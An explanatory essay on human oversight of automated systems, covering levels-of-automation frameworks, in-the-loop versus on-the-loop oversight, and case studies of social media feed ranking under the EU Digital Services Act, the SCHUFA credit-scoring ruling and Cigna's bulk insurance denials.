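# Human oversight across the spectrum of automation, from recommender systems to robots and trading agents

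## Where an AI output goes and how work is divided with a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that someone assigned to the task monitors an AI system and intervenes when needed to reduce harm. The idea is older than AI. Engineers and psychologists worked on it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and factory production, where a machine did part of the job and a person monitored it. The same problem now arises with software that ranks posts on a social network, scores loan applicants, steers cars, moves robot arms and trades shares. A person's options for dealing with a bad output vary widely among these systems. A loan officer can leave a form unsigned, but if a trader notices a bad order one second late, the exchange has often already filled it.

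Oversight is separate from accountability, which means having to explain a harm and bear its legal, financial or professional consequences. A person can have one without the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it.

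### Three routes from output to effect

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a widely used definition of an AI system, and its members approved a revised version in November 2023. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. In its explanatory memorandum on the definition, the OECD (2024) says that predictions leave the most to a person, followed by recommendations and then decisions.

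A car's braking system can illustrate prediction, recommendation and decision. The software may predict that a patch of pixels in the camera image is a pedestrian, recommend that the driver brake, or decide to brake and apply the brakes itself. The camera and model can be identical in all three versions, but the driver controls the brakes in the first two and the software applies them in the third.

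In engineering, an actuator is whatever turns an output into an effect on the environment, such as a brake or a robot arm. The OECD also counts people as possible actuators. For example, when a driver hears a warning tone and brakes, the system's output affects the car through her action.

An AI output can affect the world in three ways. A person can act on it, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because software marked a shadow on a scan. A machine can move in response to it, as a self-driving car does. Software can also carry it out without any physical movement, as in automated share trading or the work of an AI agent, which is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to take many steps toward a goal.

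Sending an AI output to a person is not necessarily safe, because the person may lack the time, knowledge or inclination to refuse it.

### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) made the best-known attempt to grade the division of work between a person and a machine in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and operators at the surface often saw little through murky water. A computer could do short stretches of the work by itself. To describe how much, Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation. A level is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does without a person.

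Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases their version and adds a right-hand column showing what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
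| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The action goes ahead |
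| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can highly automate one stage and barely automate another. They think designers should choose how much to automate each stage mainly by the effects on human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

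Four systems show how the two schemes work together. A social media feed is the output of a recommender system, which selects and ranks items for a person to choose from. A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. An order router is a brokerage program that picks an exchange for each share order and sends the order there. The placements below are rough and assume a typical design.

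| System | Acquiring information | Analysis | Decision | Action | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | Automatic | Automatic | Software ranks, user picks | Software displays, user opens | 3 for what the user opens, 7 or higher for what appears |
| Credit score | Automatic | Automatic | Loan officer | Loan officer, or software once the officer approves | 4 or 5 |
| Car with emergency braking | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | 7 |
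| Order router | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | 7 or 8 |

The feed gets two numbers because it involves two choices. The software chooses a short list of posts on its own, and the user chooses which of them to open. Someone who considers only the user's click will put the feed near the manual end of the scale. The credit score's level also depends on who makes the choice. If the lender programs its software to reject every applicant below a cut-off, the loan officer no longer makes that decision, and the same score belongs at level 7 or above.

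### What a single number leaves out

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge rejected the idea that automation simply passes a fixed quantity of work from the person to the machine, as a scale from 1 to 10 can suggest. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) summarises her argument as saying that automation changes the human part of a job and often makes it more demanding, just when the person has less practice and less to keep them engaged.

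Some self-steering cars rely on the driver to take over when they fail, but how ready the driver is depends on how much driving the car has left her to do. Adding automation makes the car depend more on a driver who is less prepared to take over, while a higher number on the scale shows only that the machine does more. Parasuraman and colleagues would not have disputed this, since they wrote that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can create new coordination work. The objection applies to people who treat the scale as a complete description.

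Human-factors researchers have raised other complaints about levels of automation. David Kaber of North Carolina State University collected several in the lead article of a journal's special issue, which EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises. Two are that the levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and that they address the wrong design question. Jamieson and Skraaning, in their response to Kaber, doubt that anyone can predict human performance from a level. In 1951 Fitts and colleagues called for data that would let designers compare how well people and machines do the same task. As late as 1985, Price complained that methods for dividing up work presumed such data existed, in large quantities and calibrated to each new design. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome models that also account for teamwork and trust.

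A level, then, is a fair description of who does what and a poor forecast of how well the person will do it.

A person's own judgment can also depend on the system. Baum and Laux test for this by asking whether the person could, at least in principle, have reached the same judgment by independent means. A judge who sees a computed risk of reoffending can still weigh the case on its own facts, but a surgeon who uses an augmented-reality display that draws tissue boundaries into her field of view could not form the same judgment without it. Their hardest example is an intensive-care clinician who supervises an early-warning system. She can override its priorities and adjust its alarms, so she is formally an outside check. But after long use she has learned to see danger the way the system's models represent it, and she does so even when she overrules it, which makes her less valuable as a check.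 Baum and Laux treat such dependence as a matter of degree and leave its measurement to future empirical work.

### The break between levels 5 and 6

Their main objection to the ten levels concerns the step from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the person is away, the computer waits for her at level 5 but acts without her at level 6, a difference that the scale presents as an increment like any other.

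Baum and Laux compare the person at level 5 to a gate and the person at level 6 to a switch. They call the gate "constitutive" because the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, such as a required approval. They call the switch "corrective" because the process runs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override the result. This distinction gives a causal meaning to two terms that people in the field use loosely. A human in the loop has the constitutive role, and a human on the loop has the corrective one.

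A mandatory signature is still a gate even when signing has become routine. When no consent is required, a supervisor who watches an output, finds nothing wrong and lets it pass has no causal effect on it. Her watching is still useful because she would have stopped a defective output.

The distinction also does not capture how well the person oversees the system. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it is in the loop but protects nobody. Baum and Laux argue that only someone in the corrective position is properly an overseer, because someone who has to act for the process to run is part of that process. This is partly a matter of definition, since an approver who reads each file and sends some back does reduce harm, and most people would call that oversight. Baum and Laux can account for her by saying that she is both operator and overseer, and their practical advice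 starts from that dual role. They recommend that an organisation either appoint an independent reviewer at a higher level to look at patterns across many decisions, or build the system to show the operator where her judgment differs from an outside benchmark.

### When the correction comes

A person who can only correct an AI's output may do so at three different times. In synchronous correction, someone watches the system live and can step in before the output takes effect. If a company holds a day's decisions for review and releases them in the evening, Baum and Laux still call the review synchronous, because the reviewer can change each decision before it takes effect.

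Asynchronous correction happens after the system has made its decisions. For example, someone reads the logs every week, finds a fault, and adjusts the parameters or orders the model retrained. This improves later decisions but does not reverse those already made.

In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits before the system runs, such as a maximum order size or a maximum speed. Every design choice constrains a machine in some way, so Baum and Laux add conditions that separate these limits from ordinary design. The limit has to fit a specific use of the system, and the person has to be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limit.

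Limits set in advance differ enough from live supervision to deserve separate treatment, although Baum and Laux classify all three timings as "on the loop". The person who chose the maximum order size may be asleep when it takes effect, and she judges the range of orders the program may place rather than any single order. Baum and Laux suspect that this kind of control will remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to follow live.

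Their example of an autonomous car combines these positions. The car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, so she is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic, but she can overrule it, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for a human to correct, so she has no live role in it. If she can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a range the law allows, she has set a limit in advance.

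So a single driver holds all of these positions on a single trip, and whether there is a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant. The decision also has to be specified for credit scores. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract.

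### What an overseer needs

A person can be in the right position to oversee a system and still do it badly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight and name four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the supplier. A broken stop button gives no causal power, nor does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

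Epistemic access is their term for knowing enough about what the system is doing, what risk is building up, which interventions exist and what each would do. It overlaps with what psychologists call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The overseer can be unsure about many things as long as she knows enough to pick an action that lowers the risk.

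Self-control means that an overseer can decide on an action and follow through. Sleep deprivation, alcohol or monotonous work can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. They count reflexes as self-controlled, such as when a worker hits the stop button in a split second to save a colleague's hand.

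Finally, an overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises an admissions system has power, knowledge and self-control, but would use them to do harm. Milder conflicts are more common. For example, a firm may ask a personnel manager both to hire the strongest candidates and to correct unfairness in the ranking, and these two duties may conflict.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On their account, a person who lacked the power to intervene, or could not have known that she should, was not morally responsible for the failure, which is a reason for caution about blame. They add that legal responsibility follows its own rules, which vary between countries and areas of law.

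All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. This is a gap because a regulator or hospital has to set a threshold. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also doubt that one person can do all the work. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for a gradual decline in the model's accuracy, and a compliance officer can require retraining.

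Some critics cited by Sterz and colleagues doubt that people can oversee AI systems at all. They point out that companies often buy these systems because human experts make mistakes, then put the same experts in charge of catching the systems' mistakes. Operators catch errors in some of the studies that Sterz and colleagues review, but in others they overlook wrong outputs or override correct ones.

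One cause of overlooked errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Researchers have tested this effect on radiologists reading mammograms. The bias is especially likely with a system that usually performs well, because people can then reasonably turn their attention to something else.

### Time to act and time to harm

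Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that defeat an overseer. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and if the option to override lasts only an instant, the person may not reach the button. A simple inequality makes the point easier to apply. It is an illustration and comes from no standard or study:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

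All times are measured from the moment the fault begins. The left side is how long the person takes to notice the fault, decide what to do, and do it. The right side is how long the fault takes to cause the harm she is there to prevent.

In a hypothetical case, a trading program starts sending faulty orders and loses $20,000 a second. The firm can survive a loss of $3 million, so the program must be stopped within 150 seconds. The person on duty sees the alarm after 40 seconds. She needs 90 seconds to rule out a display error and decide to shut the program down, and another 45 to find and use the right control. She makes no mistakes, but the program stops after 175 seconds, 25 seconds too late, and the firm has lost $3.5 million.

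Training might reduce the 90 seconds slightly, while a limit set in advance gives the person more time to act. Suppose the firm had halved the maximum order size, and that this halved the losses to $10,000 a second. The firm would then have 300 seconds, and the same person, reacting at the same speed, would stop the program in time, with a loss of $1.75 million. The firm could also have installed a hard block, an automatic limit that, unlike a warning, the person at the controls cannot override. If the block halts all trading once losses reach $1 million, the firm no longer depends on her speed, but it does depend on whoever chose the figure.

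The inequality applies differently at each level of the scale. At level 6, the veto window must be longer than the entire left side of the inequality, or the person cannot veto in time. At level 5, a faulty action cannot begin until someone approves it, so the time is counted from the approval. Time pressure at this level comes from the queue of requests waiting for an answer and from cases where delay itself causes harm. In emergency braking, no human can react fast enough.

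With slow harms, the difficulty is noticing them. If a ranking system shifts what millions of people read over several months, overseers have plenty of time to act. But no alarm goes off when the harm begins, so the time to notice it can be longer than everything else in the inequality.

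## Social media feeds: recommendations nobody reviews one by one

Billions of people read posts that a recommender system has picked for them. Nobody has to approve a pick before the software displays it. Moderators can take down individual posts, but they do not review the order of posts in each user's feed. Users choose which of the displayed posts to open. The company's staff set the ranking rules beforehand and revise them after seeing results.

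### One feed request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because much of its ranking code is public. xAI, which builds the software, released the code on 20 January 2026 and a major update on 15 May, according to a walk-through by nisalrenuja (2026). The live system may use settings that are not in the public code.

When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the software fetches her recent likes, replies and reposts and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from those accounts, while Phoenix Retrieval uses machine learning to find posts from the rest of X. The software then adds details to each candidate, such as its text and media. With the May update, described in xAI's *x algorithm*, it also loads a history of what the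 feed has already served her.

Next, a model predicts how likely she is to react to each candidate in particular ways, such as liking it. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes this model as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, adapted from xAI's own Grok. The software combines the predictions into a score:

$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

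Each $p$ is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each $w$ is that reaction's weight. A negative weight lowers a post's score. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, gives two weights from Twitter's older system, which it attributes to a leaked file: roughly −369 if a user reports the post, and +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. On those figures, a 1% chance of a report would cancel out about a 5% chance of such a reply. The software then sorts the posts by score, filters some out and displays the highest-scoring ones.

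The table shows a small ranking with invented numbers. A like is weighted at 1 and a press of the "not interested" button at −5. The last two columns give the scores when a long view is weighted at 1 and at 0.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a long view | Chance of "not interested" | Score, long view = 1 | Score, long view = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme diet video | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
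| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| News report | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The diet video's first score is 0.05 + 0.60 − (5 × 0.03) = 0.50, which puts it at the top. Without the credit for long views, it drops to the bottom. If the screen has room for two posts, the first setting shows the user the diet video and the photo, and the second shows the photo and the news report. The posts, the predictions and the user are the same in both cases.

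### Why the user is not the overseer

The user is in the loop when she opens a post, but not when the software selects what appears on her screen. In the example, she does not know that the news report came third, or that it would have appeared if someone had chosen a different weight. Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access is not met, because she sees neither the rejected posts nor the objective, the score that the software maximizes.

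She also has little power to change the feed. She can unfollow an account, press "not interested" or close the app. The first two affect only her own later feeds, and the company's weights determine by how much. She may unintentionally push the feed in a direction she dislikes. If she watches the diet video to the end because it upsets her, the software records the same long view as if she had enjoyed it.

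Oversight of a feed therefore means controlling the objective and measuring the harm across many users. An employee who looked at one diet video in one person's feed would usually have no reason to intervene, since the harm may come from the fiftieth such video in a month. Staff can set limits in advance, such as a cap on how many similar videos appear in a row. They can also test a new weight on a random group of users and compare that group's averages with everyone else's. This is asynchronous correction, in Baum and Laux's terms.

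The results depend on what the company measures and for how long. A test that records only clicks and viewing time cannot show that users became sadder. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a ranking change, so a two-week test could miss the lasting effect.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

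Outside researchers have mostly studied political effects, especially affective polarization (hostility toward supporters of the opposing party). During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. They tried chronological order, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

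Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a feed-ranking experiment on X without the platform's help. *Science* published the study in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. In one experiment the server moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in a parallel experiment it added more of them. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged.

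The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed it. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimates. In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were rarer, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X.

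About 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, said the extension had not affected their experience of X, although it had cut one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91%. People who don't notice a change that large cannot easily oversee the ranking themselves.

Stray and colleagues used the same technique on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new rankings. Each ranking changed people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds together over six months around the 2024 election. The first raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and the second also lowered posts with insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, and the fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth inserted news from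 95 outlets.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small compared with the normal variation in people's answers. The gap between how warmly participants rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Individually, only the ranking that also lowered outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy across party lines, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

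This is modest evidence. Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic. The final survey drew only 3,739 responses, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed. But all five estimates for polarization point in the same direction as the result from Piccardi and colleagues.

The commercial effect was small. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking may not be the best available compromise between profit and social benefit. A company that rejects a safer ranking because users would leave should therefore have to show the test results.

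### What the null results show

A third experiment makes the 2020 studies less reassuring. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The sample was 4,965 people, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

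Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one made users more active and shifted some of their opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

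The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* attributes the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after the researchers switched the algorithm off. Nature Asia reports that these accounts included conservative activists, and that the algorithm showed more posts from activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

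The Meta experiments removed the algorithm for people who had already used it, often for years. If early exposure has a lasting effect, switching the algorithm off will change little, even if switching it on changed a lot. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence that removing the algorithm for a few months does not depolarize established users, but weak evidence that the algorithm never affected them.

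There are other explanations for the gap. X in 2023 had different owners and content from Facebook in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues argue that switching to chronological order changes many things at once, whereas their own intervention targeted hostile posts directly. The newer work also includes null findings. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in which party people identified with, and Stray and colleagues note that the same experiment did not change affective polarization. Ranking can shift some attitudes slightly, but none of these experiments shows that feeds caused the long rise in American polarization.

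A safety team at X that tracked only affective polarization would have recorded no effect in 2023 and missed the change in opinions. Even if the team had noticed the change later, restoring the old feed would not have undone it.

### The Digital Services Act and its enforcement

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. It does not expressly require them to publish numerical weights. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. They must pay for an independent audit every year. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess the risks that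 their design creates and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) discusses both articles.

The option without profiling puts the burden on users, and few choose it. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users use the non-personalized feed, according to an EU official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting. The duties to assess and reduce risk are more promising because they apply to the company, which controls the weights.

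In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these rules for the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalized recommendations. In July it reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, which Meta disputes (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*).

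On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor effectively reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them. Officials called this the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Martin adds that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but investigators thought the company had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards.

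The Commission objects largely to how TikTok's algorithm weights different signals. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express request to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. In the invented ranking, dropping viewing time moved the diet video to the bottom. Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* includes a statement from TikTok calling the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

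These findings are preliminary. TikTok can respond, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Világgazdaság counts this as the fifth time the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU platform rules, so far without a fine. X received the first fine under the DSA, £104 million, in December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. By early November 2026, no platform had paid a DSA fine over engagement-based ranking.

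An official told reporters that the TikTok investigation concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. Such evidence is difficult for researchers outside the companies to collect. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Browser extensions let researchers work without the platforms' cooperation, but the ones in these experiments worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

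## Credit scores and insurance denials: decisions a person only signs

A person often signs off on a refused loan or a rejected insurance claim, whereas nobody signs off on the order of posts in a feed. If the refusal cannot take effect until that person acts, she is in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, even if her signature is routine. A German credit agency and an American health insurer have both been to court over decisions in which a person nominally had the final say.

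### The refused loan behind the SCHUFA ruling

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts how likely a person is to repay by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they have. It sells the resulting score to banks and other firms.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

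In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Wiesbaden court asked whether SCHUFA's score was already such a decision, or only preparation for one the lender made later.

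The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The judges read "decision" broadly, to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score is too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

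The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no sure way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that much of the ruling depends on the factual finding about refusals. A lender that treated the score as one consideration among several might not be drawing strongly on it, and then the same score would not be a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers behave. This makes the rule harder to apply, but it directs attention to what the loan officer does with the score.

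### What Article 22 requires

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a national or EU law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The court reads the exception for national laws as requiring the same minimum safeguards.

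The EU Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German provision on scoring could authorise SCHUFA's practice, and noted that court's serious doubts. It did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law, and it did not order anyone to give OQ a loan.

In a later case, C-203/22, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

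Suppose an agency tells a rejected applicant that she would have passed if it had not recorded an unpaid phone bill from 2023. She can check whether she paid the bill. A list of 200 numerical weights would be more complete but would not tell her what to dispute. A loan officer who reviews the refusal needs the same kind of information.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Health insurers in the United States often refuse to pay for tests they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

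Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Staff list the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each procedure necessary. When a claim arrives, the software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the company, who signs the denial. On the ten-level scale, payment is at level 7 or above because it needs no person's approval, and denial is at level 5 because it needs a signature.

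Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency in 2021. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

According to ProPublica, company documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An average of this kind is the total time divided by the number of cases:

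$$\frac{360{,}000 \text{ seconds}}{300{,}000 \text{ claims}} = 1.2 \text{ seconds per claim}$$

ProPublica does not show the division behind its published average, so the total of 360,000 seconds is calculated back from that average. It equals 100 hours of work, shared among all the doctors. One former Cigna doctor described a faster pace of about 10 seconds for 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each.

The time spent per claim can also be roughly estimated without the 1.2-second figure. An internal Cigna spreadsheet lists 121,000 denials for one medical director in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days in those months and did nothing else, she had 1,152,000 seconds, or about 9.5 seconds per claim, which is still too little to read a medical file. This estimate assumes that the spreadsheet column counts denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did. Cigna did not respond to detailed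 questions about the numbers.

For comparison, Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding a prior authorization, a request to approve expensive care in advance. Some doctors thought even this was too short, according to a later ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, defended it as a way to save money. Processing a denial ordinarily can cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had been paying such claims without looking at them. Muney said that PxDx let the company cheaply refuse claims it had a right to refuse, including claims for useless or harmful care. Unnecessary tests raise costs for everyone in a health plan, so this is a serious argument for automatic checks, but it does not show that the doctor's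 signature adds anything. Muney himself said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

The people who write the list have far more influence over denials than the people who sign them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was paying for the test in every case, and its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. To prevent wrong denials on a large scale, someone would have had to intervene in that decision.

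### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology without algorithms or AI. Cigna says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, and only after the patient has been treated. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code or appeal. Cigna adds that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and that the savings go to its clients.

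The company also reports that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. This figure counters the charge that Cigna built the system only to deny claims. But it does not show what doctors did with the other 6%, the claims for which their review was supposed to matter.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients' own complaint alleged that doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading of the plans in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language.

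At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. He also dismissed much of the case, partly because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment for their particular treatments. For three of them, including the lead plaintiff, Cigna supplied evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. The other patients could still pursue the claim that Cigna breached its duty to plan members by handing medical decisions to PxDx.

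In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label matters little for oversight, because a doctor can sign a denial without real review whether it comes from a fixed table of codes or a neural network.

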